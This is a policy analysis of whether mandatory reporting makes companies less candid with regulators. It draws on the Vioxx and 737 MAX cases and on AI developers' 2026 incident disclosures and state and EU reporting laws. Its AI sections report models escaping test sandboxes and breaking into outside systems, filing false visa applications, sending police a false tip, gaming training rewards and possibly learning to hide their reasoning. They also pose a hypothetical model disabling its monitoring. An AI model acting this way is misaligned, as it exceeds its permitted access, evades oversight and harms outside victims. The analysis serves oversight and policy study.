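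The FDA has not published the letters consistently since then. It stopped publishing new ones in April 2026, after an unnamed company petitioned for more say over what the agency released, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). It released 14 more in July, and Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* describes a proposed rule that would give the practice a firmer legal basis. On November 12, Liu (2026) reported another apparent pause in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. But the FDA has since posted two letters it sent in November, and Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, advises companies to write their press releases assuming that investors will soon read the letter too.

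### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials without any sign of extra heart attacks or strokes, according to the Senate testimony of Sandra Kweder, an FDA official. Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR, which compared a high dose of Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. Those on Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks. Merck said this was because naproxen protected the heart.

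Merck did tell the FDA about this. The trial ended in March 2000 and the FDA had the results in June, according to Grassley (2004), *Opening Statement of U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa*. But in September 2001 the FDA accused Merck of promoting the drug to doctors with a campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of VIGOR, according to BioCentury's *FDA warns Merck on Vioxx promotion* (2001).

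A less famous part of the story says more about candor with a regulator. Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease, and these trials compared it with a placebo, so nobody could credit the comparison drug with protecting the heart. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, used documents from lawsuits to compare what Merck knew about deaths in two of the trials with what it sent the FDA:

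| Merck's count of deaths | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal memo, April 2001 | 34 of 1,069 patients | 12 of 1,078 patients |
| Report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 of 1,067 patients | 17 of 1,075 patients |

In the memo, a Merck statistician counted deaths among everyone assigned to each group, including people who had stopped taking their pills. After adjusting for age and sex, the statistician estimated that the risk of death on Vioxx was about three times the risk on placebo. In its report to the FDA, Merck counted deaths differently in each trial, and in the larger one it left out deaths that occurred more than 14 days after a patient stopped treatment. Merck concluded there that the deaths showed no specific increase in risk.

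Leaving out later deaths can be reasonable, because it limits the analysis to the period when a drug is acting. But it misses harm that continues after someone stops taking the drug, and the people who stop may be those the drug has made ill. Merck had done the calculation both ways and sent the FDA the more reassuring result.

The FDA noticed the excess deaths in the smaller trial anyway. In December 2001 it wrote to Merck that they were unlikely to be due to chance, and asked whether the safety board and ethics committees overseeing the trials knew about them. Merck replied that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". It also said that the larger trial had no safety board and that it hadn't told the ethics committees, because it saw no safety problem.

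A month before the FDA asked, Merck had circulated internal meeting slides that combined the results of all three of its Alzheimer's trials. Whichever way Merck counted, patients on Vioxx had died about two and a half times as often as patients on placebo. The larger trial continued for about two more years, during which 20 more patients died in the Vioxx group and 12 in the placebo group. Merck gave the FDA the full count in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment.

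The two researchers saw the documents because one of them had worked for a lawyer suing Merck. Merck's side said that the company had rebutted the allegations in court and had later sent the FDA the revised figures, according to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*. This response answers a charge that Merck hid the figures permanently, but not a charge that it delayed sending them.

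This was a bad case of minimal compliance. Merck filed its report on time and answered the FDA's letter, even admitting that the trial had no safety board. The FDA had asked who knew about the deaths. If it had asked for all of Merck's analyses of them, Merck would have found it much harder to reply without producing the April memo. But the FDA could ask a pointed question only because it already had a compulsory report, and even Merck's flattering count was enough to worry the agency.

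The FDA did too little with the information it had. It took until April 2002 to add the VIGOR results to the drug's label. Graham (2004), who worked for the agency, complained in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* that it had kept the results out of the "Warnings" section and that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. Berman (2021) also blames the FDA's outside advisers for sidestepping the heart risk in 2001. Kweder, also of the FDA, told senators in 2004 that all of Merck's trials of long-term use had included safety monitoring committees, although Merck had told the agency three years earlier that one trial did not.

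Merck withdrew Vioxx from the market in September 2004, after an independent board monitoring another placebo trial, of patients prone to colon polyps, decided that the company should stop the trial because of heart attacks and strokes. The outside board had already seen the data, so Merck had very little left to conceal when it contacted the FDA on September 27 and told the agency the next day that it was withdrawing the drug.

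Merck agreed in 2011 to pay $950 million over its marketing of Vioxx, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*. It pleaded guilty to promoting the drug for a use the FDA hadn't approved. The civil settlement covered the government's complaints about Merck's statements on heart safety, so Merck wasn't criminally convicted over its handling of the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials.

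### The 737 MAX

Boeing can't sell an airliner until the FAA certifies that it meets safety rules. The FAA also decides how much training pilots need to switch from an earlier version. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could learn to fly the 737 MAX without simulator training, and it had agreed to give Southwest a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots turned out to need that training.

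The MAX had bigger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. A faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018, and the same thing happened on a flight in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing staff had discussed how to describe MCAS as early as 2013. According to notes of a meeting that year, they worried that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact", and they decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, Boeing gave the FAA a vague description because the FAA's response to a frank one would have been expensive for Boeing.

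Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only in sharp, high-speed turns, which airline pilots almost never make. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The company's chief technical pilot for the MAX had already told the FAA's training specialists about the narrower version and asked them to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. That November, after seeing MCAS behave unexpectedly in a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He didn't correct what he had told the FAA. The FAA approved the lighter training in 2017, and its training specialists didn't learn what MCAS could do until after the first crash.

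In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those specialists. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines. But a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot in 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes.

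Other Boeing employees had told other people at the FAA about the low-speed version. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency's test pilots knew about it, but important certification engineers and the training specialists did not. So the failure was partly poor communication inside both organizations, much as at Goldman Sachs in London. If Parliament had AISI test models and gave another body the power to act on the results, a developer could be frank with AISI's testers and the other body might still never get the information it needed.

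The FAA also depended on roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who were authorized to do certification work on its behalf. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The House committee found that several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the result, and that none reported it to the agency. Because they were supposed to represent the regulator, this was more serious than a company failing to volunteer information. A law that let AI developers certify their own models through designated staff would put those staff in the same position.

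Congress responded in December 2020 with a more specific mandate that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The law also penalizes supervisors who interfere with authorized employees. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganized these employees' work in a way that made retaliation less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

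### What companies ask the FDA before they apply

Drug companies also approach the FDA voluntarily. A company can ask for a meeting before it first gives a drug to people, after the mid-stage trials to plan the large, expensive final ones, and before it applies for approval. It can also ask for one when a problem comes up. The law requires few of these meetings, yet the FDA gets thousands of requests a year.

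Before each meeting, the company sends the FDA a list of questions and the supporting data. FDA staff usually reply in writing before the meeting, the two sides discuss whatever is still in dispute, and the FDA issues minutes. The questions themselves can be revealing, since a company that asks how often to test patients' livers has probably seen signs of a liver problem.

Drug companies consult the FDA early because it can refuse to approve their drugs. A final-stage trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company would much rather hear an objection to the trial's design before paying for it. Companies also have to report serious unexpected reactions during trials. Their willingness to consult a regulator that can block their drugs complicates the claim that people talk freely only to bodies with no power over them. An AI law that required testing without giving anyone a say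 over release would not give developers the same reason to consult testers early.

A company that meets often with the FDA isn't necessarily candid with it. Companies have more reason to raise problems the FDA can help them solve than problems that might end the project. Some also ignore the FDA's advice. Chahal and colleagues found that in 27 of the 103 letters refusing an application, the FDA pointed out earlier advice or questions that the company hadn't acted on. The makers of aprotinin, a drug used to limit bleeding in surgery, failed to mention a safety database at a meeting of the FDA's advisers, according to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*.

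The FDA's publication of rejection letters has made drug companies more guarded with the agency, according to Eva Temkin, a lawyer who represents them. She told a conference in June 2026 that she was already seeing "a lot of retrenchment" from the open dialogue that companies used to have with the FDA (Eglovitch 2026, in *Expert*). Companies were more worried about what would go into meeting minutes, because they feared that the FDA might publish those next.

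Temkin opposes the policy and gave no figures, so this is one person's impression and may be biased. But it is plausible and fits what happened in Denmark when aviation reports became public in 1997. Companies had needed the FDA's approval for decades before the change, so that requirement can't explain why they would become less willing to talk. If Temkin is right, they became more guarded because they could no longer count on confidentiality.

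### The trouble with learning from disasters

Investigators examined Merck and Boeing because patients and passengers had died. Concealment makes disasters more likely, so anyone who studies only disasters will find a lot of concealment. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* examined products chosen because they had caused very serious reactions. It suggests that for ten of 15 drugs, the FDA had overlooked the danger and the manufacturer had hidden data about it.

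The share of all drug companies that hide dangers could still be far below two-thirds. Suppose the makers of 50 out of 1,000 products conceal something serious, and 20 of those 50 products lead to a disaster, along with 10 of the other 950. Investigators looking into the 30 disasters will find concealment in 20 of them, or two-thirds, although the makers of only 5 percent of the products concealed anything.

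Investigations can also undercount concealment, because a company that hides a danger may never be investigated if it gets lucky. Audits of every report a regulator receives avoid some of these problems, so the studies of late reports are a better guide to ordinary behavior than the Vioxx case. Random checks, like those on the polluting plants in Gujarat, would be better still.

The two cases also cannot show what Merck or Boeing would have said under a voluntary system. A defender of voluntary testing could argue that Merck's statistician might have called an FDA that had no power over the drug. But an FDA without that power would also have had no right to the July 2001 report, which prompted its questions about the deaths. Merck also kept the April memo from the public and the ethics committees, neither of which could have refused to approve Vioxx. The ethics committees could still have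 hurt Merck, though, by stopping the trial at their own hospitals.

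## What AI developers have told governments so far

Courts and congressional committees forced the release of the documents that revealed what Merck and Boeing had kept from their regulators. Nobody has yet obtained an AI developer's files in that way, so most of the evidence on what developers tell governments comes from the developers themselves. The evidence is also recent, with nearly all the serious incidents dating from 2026 and some still under investigation.

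### Flaws that the testers found

In the best-documented successes of voluntary testing, the testers discovered flaws. OpenAI described several in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic published a similar account the same month and said that one of the testers' discoveries had led it to redesign part of its safeguards.

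These cases show that access was useful. They are weaker evidence about candor, because the companies apparently didn't know about the flaws and so couldn't have disclosed them. But OpenAI had also told AISI how its unreleased safeguards worked, which probably made the flaws easier to find. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts such openness when both sides want much the same response, and here both wanted the flaws fixed, which took little effort.

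Government testers did not always get models before release during the same period. Google told Time magazine in summer 2025 that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to AISI only after releasing the model that March. Britain had no law requiring testing, so a mandate could not have discouraged Google from sharing the model earlier.

### What the safety frameworks promise

Developers' standing promises to governments mostly appear in their safety frameworks, which are company policies on handling the worst risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most of the companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development,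 or would take them "as appropriate", and an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has broken such a promise.

The promises to inform governments are just as loose. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model crossed one of the framework's danger thresholds and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, "we aim to share information with appropriate government authorities". Google decides whether the risk is material, whether anything has mitigated it and which authorities are appropriate, so it could keep this promise without ever informing a government. Anthropic's 2024 policy was firmer, committing the company to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the basic level of protection. But that commitment depends on how a model is classified, so an engineer's doubts about a test wouldn't trigger it.

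Descriptions of what companies have already shared can be equally vague. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) recounts eight months of disrupting hackers, fraudsters and others who had tried to misuse Claude, and says the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". That could mean dozens of prompt, detailed reports or a handful of brief ones.

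Stelling and colleagues point out that California can now fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives developers a financial reason to promise little. This is one way a law could make companies less forthcoming, as the candor argument claims. But the frameworks in the study were already vague when developers wrote them, before California's law took effect.

### A year of compulsory reports

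From January 2024, the United States required developers of the largest AI models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of safety tests they had run. President Biden created the requirement in an October 2023 executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president give orders to industry. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025.

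OpenAI and Anthropic signed their voluntary testing agreements with the US institute in August 2024, seven months into this mandate. The institute was part of the Commerce Department, the same department that was requiring the companies to submit reports. In November and December, the American and British institutes published the results of joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. If compulsion generally makes developers withdraw from informal cooperation, that effect should have appeared in this case.

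The mandate was mild, though. It covered only models trained with more computing power than probably any developer had used when the order came out, and the department proposed detailed rules in September 2024 but never finished them. The filings also stayed secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they contained more than the minimum. Developers had to report the results of tests they had run, which in Polinsky and Shavell's model gives them a reason to run fewer, but no public evidence shows whether any developer did so.

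The repeal should have allowed a second comparison, because if the mandate had made developers guarded, they would have become more candid once it ended. CAISI's 2025 discoveries in ChatGPT Agent are equally consistent with greater candor and with a young institute getting better at testing.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had done it after getting out of an internal test of their hacking ability. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls the break-in the first known autonomous cyber incident involving AI systems that weren't yet available to the public.

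*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI recognized the intruders as its own models only after Hugging Face, the victim, announced the break-in. OpenAI therefore couldn't have warned AISI or CAISI about the attack before then. An OpenAI spokesperson later told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The public doesn't know which authorities those were, or when OpenAI contacted them.

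Earlier warning signs are more relevant to candor. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In early September, a report linked a swarm of agents to the takeover of a little-known German wiki, which had also happened in May, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Telling a government tester that month that agents were behaving strangely would have been the kind of candor that defenders of voluntary testing have in mind, but neither OpenAI nor the testers have said whether anyone at the company did so.

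OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another research nonprofit, to study the incident, but limited them to the 18 days from June 26 through July 13. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and responded. They reported in detail on what the agents did, but could say little about what OpenAI's staff knew in May and whom they told, which a broader investigation might have settled.

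OpenAI still disclosed much that it could have kept private. The day before it claimed responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it announced that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped from its test environment. In August, OpenAI staff revealed at a security conference in Las Vegas that the agents had coordinated with one another, according to Fortune (2026). The company later published a technical report.

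OpenAI disclosed much of this after Hugging Face, the victim, had gone public, when silence would have looked terrible. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, detection was by then almost certain, so we can't infer from OpenAI's openness in late July what it would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's first disclosure is better evidence, because apparently nobody was about to expose the company. OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. It started on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. On July 27 it notified the organizations and the contractor that had built the tests, and on July 30 it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organizations it had reached by July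 27 hadn't noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic's disclosure counts against the prediction that firms share moderately bad news and withhold the worst. But disclosing carried unusually little risk that week, because a rival had just admitted to something that looked worse and Anthropic listed the ways in which its own incidents were less alarming. Hacking is also a crime, so a company that discovers its models have broken into other people's systems has legal reasons to tell the victims, regardless of AI law. Anthropic's account names no government body among those it notified, though it may have told some privately.

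The next disclosure came from a government tester, AISI, which reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during AISI's own July tests. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). No law required AISI to publish this, and the incident must have been uncomfortable for an institute whose job is to test models safely. Government testers also have bad news to report, and developers may want candor from them.

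In the same August post, Anthropic described the kind of problems an engineer might mention informally in a phone call. In February it had discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. It had also found that some training runs had accidentally used models' private reasoning to train them, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than a tenth of those it was using. A tester examining the finished models might never have discovered any of this. AISI may have heard about it in the spring, or may have learned of it only when the post was made public on August 31.

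Anthropic's third disclosure, on September 9, added a fourth break-in, from January, that the company's July search had missed. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR's independent review. Anthropic also withdrew its July statement that the incidents looked more like operational failures than misaligned behavior by the models. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. The company said it should have avoided such strong claims, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

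This supports the candor argument. Anthropic published early, got an important part wrong and corrected it within six weeks, and readers were better off than if it had waited until September. A company that could be fined for an inaccurate report might well have waited. A law could avoid this by accepting a short first notice and a fuller report later, as Arnold and Llerena suggest for cases where fast reporting would interfere with fixing the problem.

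In a fourth disclosure, on October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted visa applications through the department's public website during testing, one in May and 19 in August. Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September.

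| Incident | When it happened | First public account | Authorities publicly known to have heard from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude enters an outside system | January | September 9, by Anthropic | None named |
| Claude models enter three organizations' systems | From April | July 30, by Anthropic | None named |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | May | September 4, by outsiders | None named |
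| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face | July | July 16, by Hugging Face | Law enforcement and others, unnamed |
| Claude acts without authorization in an AISI test | July | August 4, by AISI | AISI ran the test |
| An Anthropic model files visa applications | May and August | October 9 | State Department, White House task force |

Where the dates are public, the long delays came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic published its first three incidents six days after identifying them, and took about two weeks at most to tell the government about the visa applications. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state. But the January break-in was in Anthropic's records for about seven months before anyone noticed it. During those months, neither complete candor nor a law requiring developers to report what they know would have led Anthropic to report it.

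Other organizations' actions shortened the delays. Anthropic found three incidents because OpenAI had admitted to one, and it found the fourth because METR needed records. Developers' own searches miss things even when the developers are trying hard. After the fourth incident, Anthropic ran a much bigger search, covering roughly 481 million transcripts, and reported no other cases as serious. The visa applications still surfaced a few weeks later, though Anthropic may not consider them comparable to a break-in.

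### "Not optional"

Until October, the Trump administration had described its arrangements with AI companies as voluntary. On October 9, after hearing from Anthropic, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said. They cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but no statute, and Curi and colleagues note that the task force didn't specify any penalties.

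The demand was a response to information that Anthropic had volunteered about its own model. The task force publicly called the model's conduct "fraudulent" and warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification. A developer that had found something similar and said nothing would have faced none of this. Arnold and Llerena had predicted in July that companies offering information voluntarily would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. In the FAA's programs, by contrast, people who report themselves are treated better than people who get caught.

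A one-sided demand on top of an existing agreement is what backfired in Kessler and Leider's experiment. If developers react as the students did, they should have become more guarded with Washington since October 9, but it is too early to tell whether they have. The task force began a 120-day program of work on October 15, which runs until mid-February 2027 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has commissioned reports on three subjects, including model control and accountability.

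The episode fits poorly with the idea that developers are candid because sharing is voluntary. Anthropic had an obvious reason to contact the State Department, which had 20 false applications in its files. The victim in OpenAI's case had already gone public. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August companies were pitching safety ideas to the White House to keep getting federal contracts. None of these motives depends on the absence of a law, though the freedom to publish a rough analysis without legal risk does. That freedom may have helped Anthropic in July, but it more clearly affected how the company reported than whether it reported.

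### Weaknesses in cryptography

In 2026, before publishing the details, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. No AI reporting law obviously required them to do so. This is the most consequential early warning that developers are known to have given a government, and it concerned other people's systems.

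In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and to restrict further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies responded on December 5 with *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, they had restricted access to the findings, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

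This is good evidence that developers will sometimes share important findings early and in confidence, but weaker evidence that they will share bad news about their own products. Finding and reporting a flaw in widely used cryptography makes a company look capable and responsible. The company gets much less credit for finding that its own model deceives its staff, and it may have to delay a launch as a result.

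After the companies reported a discovery, the NSA asked them to stop the research that had produced it. A developer that expects this response has a reason to finish its work before reporting it. The NSA may have had excellent reasons, since a leaked attack could do enormous damage, although the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that slowing the research would be a mistake. This incentive to delay arose under a voluntary arrangement. The NSA and the companies also wanted different responses to the discovery, and in Crawford and Sobel's model, that kind of disagreement makes people vaguer.

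The NSA also decides which models count as "covered" under Trump's June order. Developers are therefore supposed to talk openly about unfinished models with the agency that has just asked two of them to stop a line of research.

### What California and the European Union have received

Two sets of incident-reporting rules were in force during these events, and neither has added much to the public record. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". The incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterward didn't meet it either, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena were less certain about the Hugging Face attack, because the law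 covers some deceptive behavior by models, but they thought it arguably didn't have to be reported.

Nobody outside California's government can say how many reports it has received under SB 53. Developers submit them confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the law's text on CounselStack exempts the reports from public records requests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law requires the state to publish anonymized totals starting in 2027.

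Developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement may come closer to compelling candor than any other in American AI law, since it covers models the public has never seen. But developers only have to summarize the assessments they have carried out. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring companies to report risk assessments encourages them to skip the assessments, or do them less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for them.

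One early dispute shows how a reporting law could make developers choose their words more carefully. In February, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The dispute was partly about a statement in OpenAI's own safety report. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. After a dispute like this, a lawyer might reasonably advise colleagues to write shorter safety reports.

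Over the summer, however, developers disclosed a fair amount voluntarily while under a narrow legal duty to report, and there is no sign that the duty replaced voluntary disclosure. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published incidents that it didn't require them to report. OpenAI then asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This evidence is limited because SB 53 requires little and most of the voluntary disclosures went to the public rather than to a tester. A law with a broad duty and heavy penalties could have a different effect.

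*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, treats SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws. It concludes that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026. Arnold and Llerena expected in July that the office would soon receive information useful to American officials. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a count of reports, and the AI Act requires it to protect confidential information. For now, we can't tell from the European rules whether compulsion makes AI developers less candid.

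### Washington and the British testers

AISI lost access that autumn for reasons unrelated to a British mandate. In early September, the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. Anthropic had said when it announced the model that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use it. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that AISI wouldn't get those models either.

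Two days after those releases, Politico reported the reason. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), an official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and that this was the policy "because they're American companies". On October 11, the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The 17 days that AISI went without new models are counted from the Politico report to the Telegraph report, though the gap had begun earlier for Mythos 5.1.

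Access returned without a British law, which gives defenders of voluntary testing some support. But it returned when the US government changed its position, and AISI's skill and good relations hadn't been enough to prevent the gap. It is less clear what a British mandate would have done. The companies would have faced a legal duty in Britain and an informal request from their own government. They might have used the duty as a reason to decline the request, or the White House might have turned its request into an order. Reynolds's fear that Britain could lose access because of a law seems more plausible after September than before.

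During the episode, Anthropic and AISI apparently kept exchanging information about the older Mythos 5 while AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1. On September 9, before that access was in place, Anthropic said that it planned to study the records of AISI's July tests of Mythos 5. An outsider who judged the relationship by the number of models AISI received would have thought it had broken down.

### The calls that nobody can count

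Outsiders can see very little of the informal sharing that the candor argument is mainly about. AISI keeps such conversations confidential, so the public could hardly tell a developer that called it with many concerns in 2026 from one that never called. The American framework for voluntary testing, which officials finished in August, was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what developers had agreed to share, let alone whether they had shared it.

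Developers' public silence has been a poor guide to what they know. In July, KQED pointed out that Google DeepMind and Meta hadn't revealed any incidents like OpenAI's, but that some might still have occurred. By the end of September, Meta and Google had both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Either company might have told a government tester months before it told the public, or it might not have known about the incidents until it looked for them.

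The secrecy weakens both sides' evidence. When Narayan defends AISI's voluntary status, he may know of dozens of useful warnings that he can't describe. Critics cite the summer's incidents as proof that developers withhold information from testers, but they have only the public record, which would look the same if AISI had heard about every incident first. The premise that developers are candid now depends largely on statements from people involved in the arrangement.

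## Legal protections for what developers report

Outsiders can't observe what developers tell AISI privately, but they can read the laws that govern what happens after a developer files a report. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require frontier developers to report serious incidents. None of the three states requires developers to submit models to a government tester. If legislators can write a mandate that doesn't punish companies for being candid, laws like these should contain the necessary clauses.

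### Five sets of rules

*California SB 53* (2025) has applied since January. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, this summer. The three laws define a reportable incident in almost identical words.

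The EU's AI Act states the duty to report in general terms, and developers can sign a code of practice that fills in the details. As far as outsiders can tell, the American voluntary framework requires no incident reports. The government still hadn't published the framework by mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*), so the last column relies on Executive Order 14409, which created it.

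| | California | New York | Illinois | EU | US voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | Emergency services office, within 15 days | Financial services department, within 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code | No reports required |
| Can the public get it? | No, only yearly totals | No, only yearly totals | No, only yearly totals | Officials must protect confidential information | Order promises nondisclosure terms |
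| Can the government use it in enforcement? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Order promises unspecified terms on use |
| Does prompt reporting lower a penalty? | No such rule | No such rule | No such rule | No fixed reduction | Order sets no penalties |
| Can employees report directly? | Yes, safety staff | No section on this | Yes, safety staff | Yes, about violations | Order is silent |

### Secret from the public but not from the attorney general

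All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests. California's legislators justified this by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. They didn't mention encouraging companies to be candid, which may be why the exemption does little to protect companies from the state.

California developers report to the emergency services office, while only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. That resembles the split between NASA and the FAA, but no clause stops the office from sharing reports with the attorney general. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires the receiving office to consider passing reports to the attorney general. Illinois developers must send each report to the attorney general themselves. As each state borrowed from the last, it gave the official who can penalize developers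 more direct access to their reports.

An incident doesn't in itself break any of these laws. But the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework, and an incident report may supply the evidence. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to review every alert about a model's behavior within a day. The model then disables its monitoring, and staff discover that an alert about this went unread for a week. All three states ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A lawyer would naturally leave out the unread alert, although a tester could probably learn more from it than from anything in the report.

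Private lawsuits are a separate risk. Neither the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* nor the Illinois law lets private parties sue over a breach of the act. In California, only the attorney general can recover the penalty. But someone injured by a model can still sue under ordinary law and ask the court to order the developer to hand over its copy of the report. An exemption from records requests limits what the agency releases but doesn't make the report privileged.

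Congress has already written stronger protections into a mandate to report hacks, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Governments generally can't punish a company using information they obtained solely from its report, and courts can't admit the report as evidence or order the company to produce it. The Act doesn't extend these protections to the company's original records, so a victim can still obtain the logs that show what went wrong. An AI law could copy these clauses almost word for word.

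The state laws do protect early reports in two smaller ways. A developer that learns more after filing can amend its report. All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but make an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's July account of its models' break-ins, which it partly withdrew in September, would probably qualify for that exception.

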